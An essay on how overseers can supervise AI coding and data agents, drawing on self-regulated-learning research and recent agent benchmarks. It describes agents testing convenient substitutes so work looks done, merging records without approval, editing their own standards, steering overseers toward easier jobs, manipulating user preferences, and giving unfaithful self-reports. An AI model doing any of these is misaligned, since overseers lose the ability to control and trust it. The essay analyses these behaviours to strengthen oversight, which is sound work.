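Overseers can get better results by introducing requirements in stages than by settling everything at the start. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 61 programming tasks. The models completed 40.3% of the tasks when they had all the requirements at once, 51.6% when a user introduced the requirements in stages, and 64.1% when the user also reported failures. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in the comparison, completed 59.0%, 68.9% and 72.1% under the same three conditions.

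The tasks explain much of the difference from the other experiments. Here the requirements only accumulated, so nothing the agent had read earlier became false. Each new request also gave the agent another session on the same program and a chance to notice problems, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of stages from the benefit of extra attempts. Even so, adding requirements seems much safer than reversing them, which is encouraging for an overseer who can't write a complete goal at the start.

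Staged work has its own weaknesses. Only 15.4% of the stages that failed their checks recovered fully within two rounds of correction, and 11.4% of the requirements that had once been met failed a later check. *EvoCode-Bench* (2026) reports a steeper decline in another set of programming tasks, where the pass rate fell below half its first-round level by the fifth round. An overseer who adds a feature therefore has reason to recheck the old ones.

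In 75.3% of the unsuccessful runs that Feng and colleagues examined, the agent skipped a relevant check of what the user would do or tested a convenient substitute. For example, a test of the part that merges records can pass while the live program still uses the old method.

#### Changes in the middle of an action

In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted agents about 60% of the way through tasks on websites to change the request. When the change was an addition, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, had succeeded on about half the tasks within ten actions of the interruption, and on only about 55% within thirty. Newer models would probably do better, but these results suggest checking on an agent soon after sending a change, because one that hasn't adapted early may not adapt later.

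An agent's reply that it has understood a new goal is weak evidence that it will achieve it. *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) tested older models as customer-service agents for an airline. It counted an agent as having recovered from a change if the agent acknowledged the new goal and did not pass the customer to a person. By this measure, GPT-4o recovered from 92.2% of changes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 79.2%, but Claude scored higher on overall task success, with 69.9% against GPT-4o's 59.5%.

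#### Goals that nobody has yet

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers started with a finished task and worked backwards, so the simulated user had a known goal from the start. *DiscoverLLM* (2026), which cites Flower and Hayes, comes closer to the writers they described. Its simulated users begin with a vague wish for, say, a poem with an animal in it, and may end up wanting a haiku about a tabby cat. They can't ask for the cat until one of the assistant's responses has led them to it. However, these users only add and sharpen requirements, and discarding requirements is also an important part of real writing.

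People using agents for research seem to discover their goals in much the same way. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a paper on AI-guided mathematical discovery, argues that users typically can't fully describe their objective at the start and rely on experiments to define it.

*How Systems Treat Intent* (2026) distinguishes among preferences the user hasn't fully formed, details the user has left open, and decisions the user made but failed to communicate. The three can look alike to an agent. A recap should reveal a decision the user didn't communicate, and a question can settle an open detail. A user whose preference hasn't fully formed may need to see a sample.

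### When the agent influences the goal

A sample helps people find out what they want, but it may also change what they want. *The Boundaries of Automation* (2026) argues that different, equally plausible sequences of AI proposals could lead similar users to different final goals. An analyst who first sees a bar chart may come to care about comparing regions, while one who first sees a line chart may come to care about growth, and neither would necessarily feel pushed.

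*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem mathematically. Standard methods give an AI system one fixed reward function. In the paper's model, the reward for an action also depends on the person's state of mind at the time, and the system's actions can change that state.

In their simplest example, a system can either leave Bob alone or expose him to conspiracy theories. Bob scores the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he then scores each further exposure at +100. The running total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. A system that maximizes the sum of the scores Bob gives at each moment will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead, although he didn't want that at the start.

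Scoring everything by Bob's first preferences avoids this result but causes other problems. If Bob already believed in conspiracies when the system learned his preferences, the system would try to keep him believing in them, even if he later changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Scoring everything by his final preferences is worse, because the system can do anything to him as long as he ends up approving.

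They compare eight ways of deciding whose preferences count, including these three, and find that each either permits undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious. The most careful one allows an action plan only if every version of the person would consider it at least as good as the system doing nothing, and in Bob's case the only plan that meets this condition is doing nothing.

One response is to make systems plan over shorter periods so that they can't benefit from slow persuasion. This would protect Bob, but a system that plans only one step ahead has an incentive to offer clickbait, since it ignores the loss of trust that follows. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, compared with how they would have developed under some baseline. The baseline is hard to choose because nobody can observe what an overseer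 would have wanted after a week without the agent.

Another reply is that some influence is welcome. Students go to teachers partly to have their minds changed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) and *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) both discuss separating legitimate changes of preference from illegitimate ones. This seems right, but Carroll and colleagues point out that the mathematics can't make this distinction. The influence may look desirable if we replace the conspiracy theories with something worthwhile, even though every number stays the same. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

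The concern has some empirical support. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a trial in which participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Before and after the trial, they reported whether they would choose an AI system or a person for conversations about personal issues. According to the paper's full title, AI support shifted preferences even when people had not chosen it.

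Clarifying questions can influence people too. *On preference manipulation in reward learning processes* gives the example of a person and an AI system making dinner together. If the system mentions which dish is healthier or more popular while asking what to cook, it could change what the person wants.

In ordinary work, the more likely danger is an agent that steers the overseer toward an easier job. Suppose an agent with 400 help pages to translate asks, "Would the 50 most-read pages be enough?" That could be excellent advice or a way to finish early, and the overseer can't tell which from the question alone. The overseer can ask what each option gives up and compare the answer with a statement of purpose written before the agent proposed anything. Bob had no such statement. But the overseer shouldn't treat the original statement as binding forever, since that would be a form of lock-in.

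### A goal record for a database migration

A hypothetical example shows how a goal record could handle these problems. A company asks an agent to prepare its customer database for a move to a new system. The database holds 20,000 customer records and 61,300 orders. On Tuesday the agent finds 600 pairs of records that may be duplicates. In 450 pairs, the records differ only in record number. In the other 150, they share a name and email address but differ in other fields, such as whether the customer accepts marketing emails.

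The agent can't satisfy everything the overseer asked for. Copying all 20,000 records meets the standard for completeness, but staff who look up a customer may find only half of that person's orders. The agent stops short of merging anything and offers three options:

- Copy everything as it stands, leaving 20,000 records and all the duplicates.
- Merge only the 450 identical pairs, leaving 20,000 − 450 = 19,550 records.
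- Merge all 600 pairs, leaving 19,400 records and a risk of combining two different people, such as a father and son who share a name and an email address.

The overseer chooses the second option on Wednesday morning, and the record changes as follows.

| Entry | Version 1, Monday | Version 2, Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | From next Monday, staff can find any customer and all their orders | Same |
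| Customer records | 20,000, all copied unchanged | 19,550, with 450 listed pairs merged and the rest copied unchanged |
| Orders | All 61,300 attached to the right customer | Same |
| Uncertain duplicates | No entry | 150 pairs kept separate and listed for the sales team |
| Limits | Leave the old database untouched; merge or delete nothing without approval | Leave the old database untouched; merge only the 450 listed pairs |
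| Deadline | Friday, 6 pm | Same |

Underneath, the record keeps a history of who proposed and decided each change. It uses the same three operations as StateForge.

| Time | Change | Proposed by | Decided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 10 am | Add a search for duplicates to the work plan | Agent | Agent |
| Wednesday, 9 am | Replace 20,000 records with 19,550, and permit 450 merges | Agent, as one of three options | Overseer |
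| Wednesday, 9 am | Add a list of uncertain pairs for the sales team | Overseer | Overseer |

#### What the agent may change alone

The agent could add the search for duplicates on its own because the search served the existing purpose and altered no data. It may also change its batch size, rewrite its scripts, reorder the work or run extra tests on a copy. The agent can undo all of these, and none of them changes the overseer's standards or limits.

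The agent needs the overseer's approval to merge records, change the expected count, move the deadline or leave out a field. It also needs approval for some changes that look harmless, such as putting every phone number into the same format. Everyone might like that change, but version 1 says to copy the records unchanged, and another program may depend on the old format.

The overseer isn't always entitled to decide either. If two records disagree about marketing emails, whoever is responsible for customers' permissions should choose between them. The record can name that person, so that the agent doesn't treat the overseer's quick approval as enough.

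#### Telling revision from drift

On Thursday the agent reports 19,550 records. It would have lost 450 customers under version 1 of the goal, but it has done what the overseer asked in version 2. In this example of revision, the history shows when the goal changed and who changed it.

Now suppose the count is 19,400. The agent has apparently merged the uncertain pairs as well, which no entry in the record permits. This looks like drift, although a faulty script might be the cause. The overseer can tell from the record that nobody approved the merges, but needs the agent's logs to find out why they happened.

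When the agent acted also matters. If it merged the 450 pairs on Tuesday, it broke the limit then in force, even though the overseer approved the same merges a day later. An overseer who overlooks the breach because the merges turned out well won't know that the agent acts before asking.

The total can also be correct when the agent has merged the wrong pairs. An agent that merged 400 of the listed pairs and 50 uncertain ones would still report 19,550. To catch this, the overseer has to compare the merged pairs with the list in version 2, which a short program could do.

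Work left over from version 1 can also cause errors. On Monday the agent may have written a test that expects 20,000 records. If nobody updates it, the test will report 450 missing customers on Thursday, and the agent may restore the duplicates. For much the same reason, Zhang and colleagues designed StateForge to remove conclusions that depend on a replaced requirement. Each replacement in the record should therefore prompt a search for tests, plans and notes that relied on the old entry.

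Finally, suppose the overseer finds on Friday that 30 customers have lost their phone numbers. Both versions of the goal required the agent to preserve them, so the overseer is reporting unfinished work and the goal stays the same. Feng and colleagues also distinguish new requirements from failures to meet old ones. If the overseer files the complaint as a new request, the agent's mistake will look in the history as if the overseer had changed their mind.

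All of this depends on who can write to the record. An agent with permission to edit the standards could merge all 600 pairs, change the expected count to 19,400 and leave a record in which everything matches. The agent should be able to propose changes and log its own decisions about how to work, but the software should accept changes to standards and limits only from the overseer or someone the overseer has named.

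## How a writer's self-regulation differs from an agent's pursuit of a goal

A writer working alone chooses the goal, writes the text and judges the result, so they need no rules about who may edit the goal. When an agent does the work, the overseer controls the goal and has to judge something they did not make. Many classroom scaffolds are less effective under this arrangement, though an overseer can sometimes compensate.

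### Judging work that someone else did

People learn a lot about the quality of their work by doing it. The English teacher who wrote for *Seventeen* would have known which passages had given him trouble and could have reread those first. An agent's overseer receives a finished page on which the guesses look much like everything else.

People also seem to remember less of the work they have partly delegated and to feel less ownership of it. *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (Hou, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found both effects in writers who used an AI assistant.

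The split weakens self-assessment prompts the most. Tracy can answer "What will you change?" because she remembers where she got stuck. An overseer answering the same question about an agent must first find out where the agent got stuck, and may just copy the agent's own explanation.

One remedy is for someone on the overseer's side to do a little of the work by hand. Suppose the sales team in the database example asks the agent to sort the 150 uncertain pairs into duplicates and separate customers. Before looking at the agent's list, someone on the team could sort 20 of the pairs. That person might discover that fathers and sons often share an email address, which makes a date of birth better evidence than a name, and could propose adding this to the goal record. If the agent agrees on 17 of the 20, then in each of the other three cases the agent is wrong, the person is wrong or the standard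 is unclear.

This works only for people who could have done the job, which rules out the shop owner who asked for a contract.

Splitting the roles of writer and overseer can also help. Writers know what they meant, so they may not notice that a paragraph leaves out a step. An overseer reads it more as a customer would and may notice the gap.

### Motivation and the feeling of being stuck

In *Interactions of Metacognition With Motivation and Affect in Self-Regulated Learning*, the psychologist Anastasia Efklides (2011) describes two levels at which learners regulate themselves. At the Person level, students bring fairly stable characteristics to a task, such as their abilities, interests, usual strategies and beliefs about themselves. A student facing a page of fractions may think "I'm good at these and I like them" and decide to make an effort. Another may decide before starting that there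 is no point.

Once the student begins, their experience of the particular task guides what they do. Efklides calls this the Task × Person level. A student who expected an easy problem may find it hard and give up, whatever they decided beforehand. In Panadero's example, a student shifts from the general goal of finishing a summary to the narrower one of checking for spelling mistakes. These experiences can also change the person. A student who often feels lost in mathematics may come to believe they are bad at it.

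People regulate much of what they do during a task through metacognitive feelings, which are feelings about their own thinking. When a word is on the tip of the tongue, people feel that they know it, so they keep searching their memory. A feeling of difficulty is unpleasant and signals slow progress, but it doesn't identify the cause, so the person looks for it. *Understanding learners' metacognitive experiences in learning to write in English* reports that people writing in a foreign language had such feelings, positive and negative, before, during and after writing.

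Efklides, in *The role of metacognitive experiences in the learning process*, traces the pleasant or unpleasant side of these feelings to two feedback loops. One compares the result so far with the goal, and the other tracks how fast the gap is closing. Suppose a programmer has 40 failing tests to fix. After one hour 20 remain, after two hours 12, and after three hours 11. The programmer has closed most of the gap, but the rate has fallen from 20 tests an hour to 8 and then to 1. Even without calculating this, they will probably feel stuck and stop to ask what has changed.

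Nobody has shown that an agent feels stuck, but it may have signals that partly serve the same function as that feeling. Ji and colleagues list several candidates, including a model's stated confidence and signals in its internal state. They consider tracking such a signal metacognitive only if the signal can affect what the system does next. An agent that reports being 60% sure and carries on regardless does not meet this condition.

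Software can supply the missing connection, for example by counting the tests fixed and pausing the agent whenever it fixes fewer than three in an hour. This replaces the programmer's feeling quite well because fixed tests are easy to count. Progress toward a persuasive report is much harder to count, and there is no obvious substitute for the English teacher's sense that his opening was banal.

Feelings can also mislead. Efklides notes that people may be confident and satisfied with a wrong answer just because it came to them fluently. Efklides is describing people's own answers, but an overseer might make a similar mistake with an agent's fluent report. A count of failing tests is not affected by fluency.

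Scaffolds that rely on motivation lose the most value when applied to agents. People benefited more from goals they had set in public, perhaps because they did not want others to see them fail. Agents have no known equivalent of that worry. Having an agent announce its goal is still worthwhile, but only because the overseer can then correct it.

#### Whether agents have goals at all

Agents plainly have goals in the behavioral sense. An agent that can't open a file may look for a copy, and if it can't find one, it may ask for one, all to produce the same report. It is less clear whether agents have goals in any further sense.

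Those who think so can point out that we infer other people's goals from much the same evidence. Some agents in the trading simulations kept to their assigned aim through dozens of rounds of contrary messages. If an internal state represents the desired result and steers the agent's choices, it functions as a goal does in a person, whether or not the agent feels anything.

Skeptics reply that this is too low a standard, since a thermostat also brings a room back to the same temperature after someone opens a window. An agent usually gets its goal from its instructions, and GPT-5.1 switched to a new goal as soon as researchers rewrote them. As far as anyone knows, an agent has no personal stake in the result. In Efklides's model, a student's goals depend on interests, self-image and memories of earlier success and failure. Efklides and Schwartz (2024) still treat such subjective experiences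 as critical to self-regulated learning.

The two sides are partly discussing different questions, one about what steers the agent and the other about whether it cares. For oversight, what steers the agent matters more, and experiments can investigate it. Suppose training has given an agent a tendency to produce reports that look complete. The goal record will contain the goal the overseer assigned, but neither it nor any planning form will reveal this tendency. An overseer is more likely to find it by giving the agent similar jobs with different instructions and looking for behavior that none of the instructions called for.

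### An agent's reasoning and its account of itself

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and the result looks like a transcript of a writer thinking aloud. However, the writers Flower and Hayes recorded could have composed their essays in silence, while a model's earlier words are part of the input it uses to produce the next ones. Its written reasoning can therefore influence what it does, which ought to make that reasoning better evidence than a writer's remarks.

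A model's self-report is still not a full or dependable account. Ji and colleagues cite research showing that models' explanations may not match what determined their answers, and that their stated confidence can be an unreliable guide to whether they are right. But they also cite a 2025 paper by Li Ji-An and colleagues, which found that language models can monitor and control some of their own internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it works. Self-reports can therefore be informative, but an overseer can't tell whether one is accurate just by reading it. Much of this research used models from 2024 or earlier, so the details may have changed.

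People's accounts of themselves have similar faults. Efklides describes metacognition as a model of one's own thinking, which people build from feelings, memories, observation and ideas they share with others. The model may be wrong. Children, for example, often use strategies without being aware of them. But there is an extra reason to doubt an agent's account. The agent learned to explain itself from text that people wrote, so it could produce a familiar human explanation whatever had happened inside it.

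Pea raises a related worry that students who use software with ready-made categories may be repeating the categories without understanding them, like Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle cues from its owner. The same worry applies to an agent filling in a form with a box for "risks considered". The agent will probably list some risks, even if none of them affected its plan.

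This weakens any scaffold that relies on the agent's account of its own work, including self-assessment questions, progress reports and recaps of the goal. A recap can still expose a misunderstanding worth correcting, but an accurate recap gives less assurance.

An overseer can sometimes test an agent's explanation by changing the evidence it cites. Suppose the translating agent says it chose Mexican vocabulary because of a sales report. The overseer could run a copy of the agent with the report edited to place the customers in Spain. If the copy still writes for Mexico and still gives the report as its reason, the explanation is wrong. The overseer should repeat the test a few times, since an agent may not make the same choice on every run.

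That is too much trouble for everyday decisions, and the log of what the agent did is usually better evidence for them anyway. The written reasoning is most useful for deciding where to look. If the agent writes that it will skip the last twenty files, the overseer should act on that at once. But the overseer can't conclude that the agent read the files just because it didn't mention skipping them.

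Asking an agent to correct itself has limits too. Ji and colleagues describe self-correction as fragile and often dependent on prompts, separate checkers or other outside support. An agent that reviews its own contract without new information may approve it again.

### Memory, speed and several tasks at once

Flower and Hayes studied one writer working on one text for about an hour. The agents that built browser games made around a thousand model calls over several hours. In a five-hour build, that is one call every 18 seconds. An overseer who spent 30 seconds reading each step would need more than eight hours to review one build, and 50 hours to review six agents running at the same time.

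A prompt to stop and reflect every half hour suits a student, but an agent working at this speed would take about 100 steps between prompts. Software can instead count steps or watch for particular events, such as the first edit outside an agreed folder, and alert the overseer only then.

Writers and agents differ in what they remember. A writer may forget a major goal within an hour but remember for years that a certain client hates long introductions. An agent may have the exact wording of its goal available and still start the next job with no memory of the last one, unless the software saves something. The main point of teaching a student to plan is to improve later work, but an agent depends on written notes to carry lessons from one job to the next. Those notes also need checking, because an agent that once wrote for readers in Spain might record that the company always wants European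 Spanish.

When several students misread an assignment, they will probably misread it in different ways, and the teacher will notice when their essays disagree, whereas copies of one model may all make the same mistake, so comparing their outputs would not reveal it. Correcting a shared instruction can, however, fix the mistake in every copy.

Being able to copy an agent also makes scaffolds easier to test. A teacher can't fairly compare a student's work on the same assignment with and without a planning sheet, because the student remembers the first attempt. An overseer can test whether the sheet helps by running copies of an agent from the same starting point, some with the sheet and some without, and can repeat the test many times if the task takes little compute.

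### Support that adjusts to the learner

The tutors whom Wood, Bruner and Ross described in 1976 used contingent support, meaning they gave more help after the learner failed and less after the learner succeeded. A tutor helping a child build the wooden pyramid might suggest looking for a bigger block, then point to one, then demonstrate by fitting two blocks together. If the child fits the next pair alone, the tutor goes back to saying little.

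Fading is the gradual withdrawal of support as the learner takes over. According to Pea, the idea was already part of the 1976 account, but the term came later, probably in a 1989 publication by Allan Collins, John Seely Brown and Susan Newman. Pea's example is the cards with sentence openings that Marlene Scardamalia and Carl Bereiter gave to young writers and always intended to be temporary.

A tutor who follows the rule needs to know whether the learner has succeeded, which is fairly easy with a wooden puzzle but much harder when the tutor sees only what a student types. Hou and colleagues studied this problem with 131 adults who each wrote three short Python programs, using a different AI tutor for each program. All three tutors ran on Claude Haiku 4.5.

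One tutor was an ordinary assistant that answered questions and wrote code on request. Another only asked questions, and gave answers only if the learner declared that they were giving up or had gone through a set number of rounds of support. The third was contingent. The researchers had listed the decisions each program depended on, such as whether a bus journey at exactly 9:00 counts as peak time. When a learner needed help with a decision, the contingent tutor went through these steps:

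1. It named the decision and pointed to where the learner could find the answer.
2. It asked again with a specific hint.
3. It worked through a similar, smaller problem and asked the learner to apply the reasoning.
4. It made that one decision itself, explained why, and moved on.

As soon as the learner resolved the difficulty, the tutor returned to the first step for whatever came next.

| Measure | Assistant | Question-only tutor | Contingent tutor |
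|---|---|---|---|
| Learner's effort, 1 to 5 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.44 |
| Frustration, 1 to 5 | 2.02 | 2.73 | 2.44 |
| Learner's messages per session | 5.0 | 14.0 | 16.8 |
| Sessions in which the learner asked the tutor to build something | 51.1% | 23.7% | 50.4% |
| Sessions in which the tutor placed its own work in the learner's workspace | 23.7% | 9.2% | 48.1% |
| Complete programs the tutor wrote in the chat, per session | 0.84 | 0.19 | 0.89 |

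Learners put in more effort with the contingent tutor than with the assistant. They also found the contingent tutor less frustrating than the question-only tutor, but this result is a little uncertain because, when asked which tutor had been the most frustrating, 40 people named the contingent tutor and 40 named the question-only tutor.

Hou and colleagues also report that the contingent tutor gave the full answer in only 6.1% of sessions, compared with 16.0% for the question-only tutor and 59.5% for the assistant. For the two tutors, however, these figures count only the sessions in which the emergency rule released the answer. The contingent tutor wrote complete programs in the chat about as often as the assistant did, so the 6.1% figure understates how often learners saw a finished program. Learners may still have settled the important decisions before receiving those programs, as the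 design intends.

The study did not test whether anyone learned more, since nobody took a later test without help. The analysis also includes only people who completed all three tasks.

#### Knowing when to fade

Learners often did not answer the tutor's question. The contingent tutor reduced its help 515 times, but only 282 of those reductions followed an answer. Most of the others followed a pasted plan or program. Hou and colleagues counted the reduction as a mistake for any open decision that the tutor later had to make itself.

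A full explanation from the learner was no safer a signal than a pasted program or a brief "it's fine." The message's subject seemed to matter instead. When the message concerned the decision the tutor was helping with, the tutor later had to make 28.8% of the open decisions, compared with 40.3% when it concerned something else.

The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is weak. The second figure covers only 72 decisions. In 20 of them, the learner had written in some detail about the wrong decision, and the tutor had to make 13 of those. The tutor had to make 16 of the other 52, or about 31%, which is close to 28.8%. Nearly all of the effect therefore comes from those 20 decisions.

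### Whether oversight should fade

An overseer who has watched an agent do good work for a month will want to check less, and there are good reasons to allow it. An overseer with too many requests to approve may stop reading them, so a permanent check may protect very little. Learners need less guidance as they gain knowledge, and stronger programming agents solved no more problems with a task list than without one. People are also tempted to remove supports that are never relaxed. Hou and colleagues cite a study in which half of 885 students switched off an AI tutor's restrictions when the software let them.

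One reason to keep an agent's supports in place is that their purpose differs from that of a student's. A teacher withdraws help because the student should eventually manage alone, whereas an overseer wants good work and remains responsible for it however well the agent performs. Keeping the supports doesn't imply that the agent has failed to learn, just as a pharmacist with 20 years of experience still checks labels.

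Pea insists that scaffolding must fade, and calls permanent support distributed intelligence, meaning that the ability to do something lies in the combination of people, tools and surroundings. Many activities are impossible without computers, and for these, Pea writes, "Fading is simply out of the question." Supervising an agent that takes a step every 18 seconds seems to be one of these activities, because no amount of practice will let a person do it without logs and alerts.

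The more time a mistake would waste, the longer an agent's record of work without mistakes should be before an overseer drops a check. Suppose a check takes 15 minutes and always catches the mistake. If a mistake would waste two hours, the check is worthwhile as long as more than one job in eight goes wrong. If it would waste 40 hours, the threshold is one in 160. After *n* jobs in a row without a mistake, an overseer can be about 95% confident that the true mistake rate is below 3/*n*. So the overseer could drop the check after 24 jobs without a mistake in the first case, but only after 480 in the second.

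The calculation assumes that the jobs are alike and that the agent stays the same. Reformatting 500 phone numbers correctly is almost no evidence that an agent can be trusted to merge customer records. Overseers should therefore expand an agent's permissions separately for each kind of action. They should also start over with each new version of the model, at least for actions that are hard to undo.

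An overseer of agents also needs to reverse the contingent tutor's rule, which dropped to the lightest help after one success and added help one step at a time after failures. The rule suits a learner, who loses only a few minutes when given too little help and may learn from the struggle. But one unsupervised merge by an agent can damage a database, so the overseer should ease checks slowly and restore them at once after a failure.

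Somebody also has to decide when to ease the checks. Pea observes that software often leaves students to choose their own help, although students who can't organize their work may not know what help they need. An overseer who can switch off a check whenever they feel confident has much the same problem. The agent is in no better position to decide. Hou and colleagues note that a learner may say they are giving up just to get the answer, and that nobody can tell from the log whether they meant it. Any rule that relaxes supervision in response to a signal rewards the agent for producing that signal, so the overseer should be able to check the signal independently.

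On balance, only some supports should fade. An overseer can drop the agent's task list when tests show that it no longer helps, and can stop requiring approval for actions that are easy to undo. The goal record, the limits and the logs should stay, because they need little attention until something goes wrong and are hard to reconstruct afterwards.

The main design idea of Hou and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They separate how much of the work a tutor does from how much the learner has to decide before getting help, and they try to keep the amount the learner decides constant. An overseer could likewise let a reliable agent do more of the work while still deciding the work's purpose and limits, and whether to take any irreversible action.

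### Teachers cannot see into minds either

A teacher might reply that none of this is unique to AI. Teachers can't see what students are thinking, so they judge from answers, drafts and mistakes. They know that students may claim to understand when they don't, but they still manage to decide how much help to give, and most do so while teaching many students at once.

The reply is right about method. An overseer doesn't need a theory of what goes on inside an agent to vary the question, ask for the working, watch for typical errors and give more freedom to agents that have used it well. The contingent tutor did something similar using only typed messages, plans and programs.

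It is less convincing about how to interpret the evidence. A teacher and a student have the same kind of mind. If a student can divide 96 by 4, 85 by 5 and 91 by 7, the teacher can be fairly sure the student can divide 84 by 6, because the teacher knows how people learn division and where they go wrong. Overseers have much less experience of how an agent's abilities relate to one another, so they can infer less from one successful job about the next. A teacher can also see boredom or confusion in a student's face, often before it affects the work. And a student who was reliable in June is still the same person in September, which may not be true of an agent.

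Teachers' methods therefore carry over to AI agents better than teachers' confidence in those methods does. One method that seems especially suitable is to give learners a series of hints and record how much support each one needs. Ann Brown and colleagues used it to measure what learners can do with help. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky had argued that this ability may differ between two children who do equally well alone, and that it is more relevant to teaching than what they can do alone.

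An overseer could do the same by giving an agent a short instruction for a job with a known answer, then adding one missing detail at a time. Of two agents that both succeed with the full instruction, one might need only one added detail and the other five. The second agent will need a fuller form and closer checking. The overseer can run this test without knowing what either agent is thinking, and can repeat it whenever the model changes.
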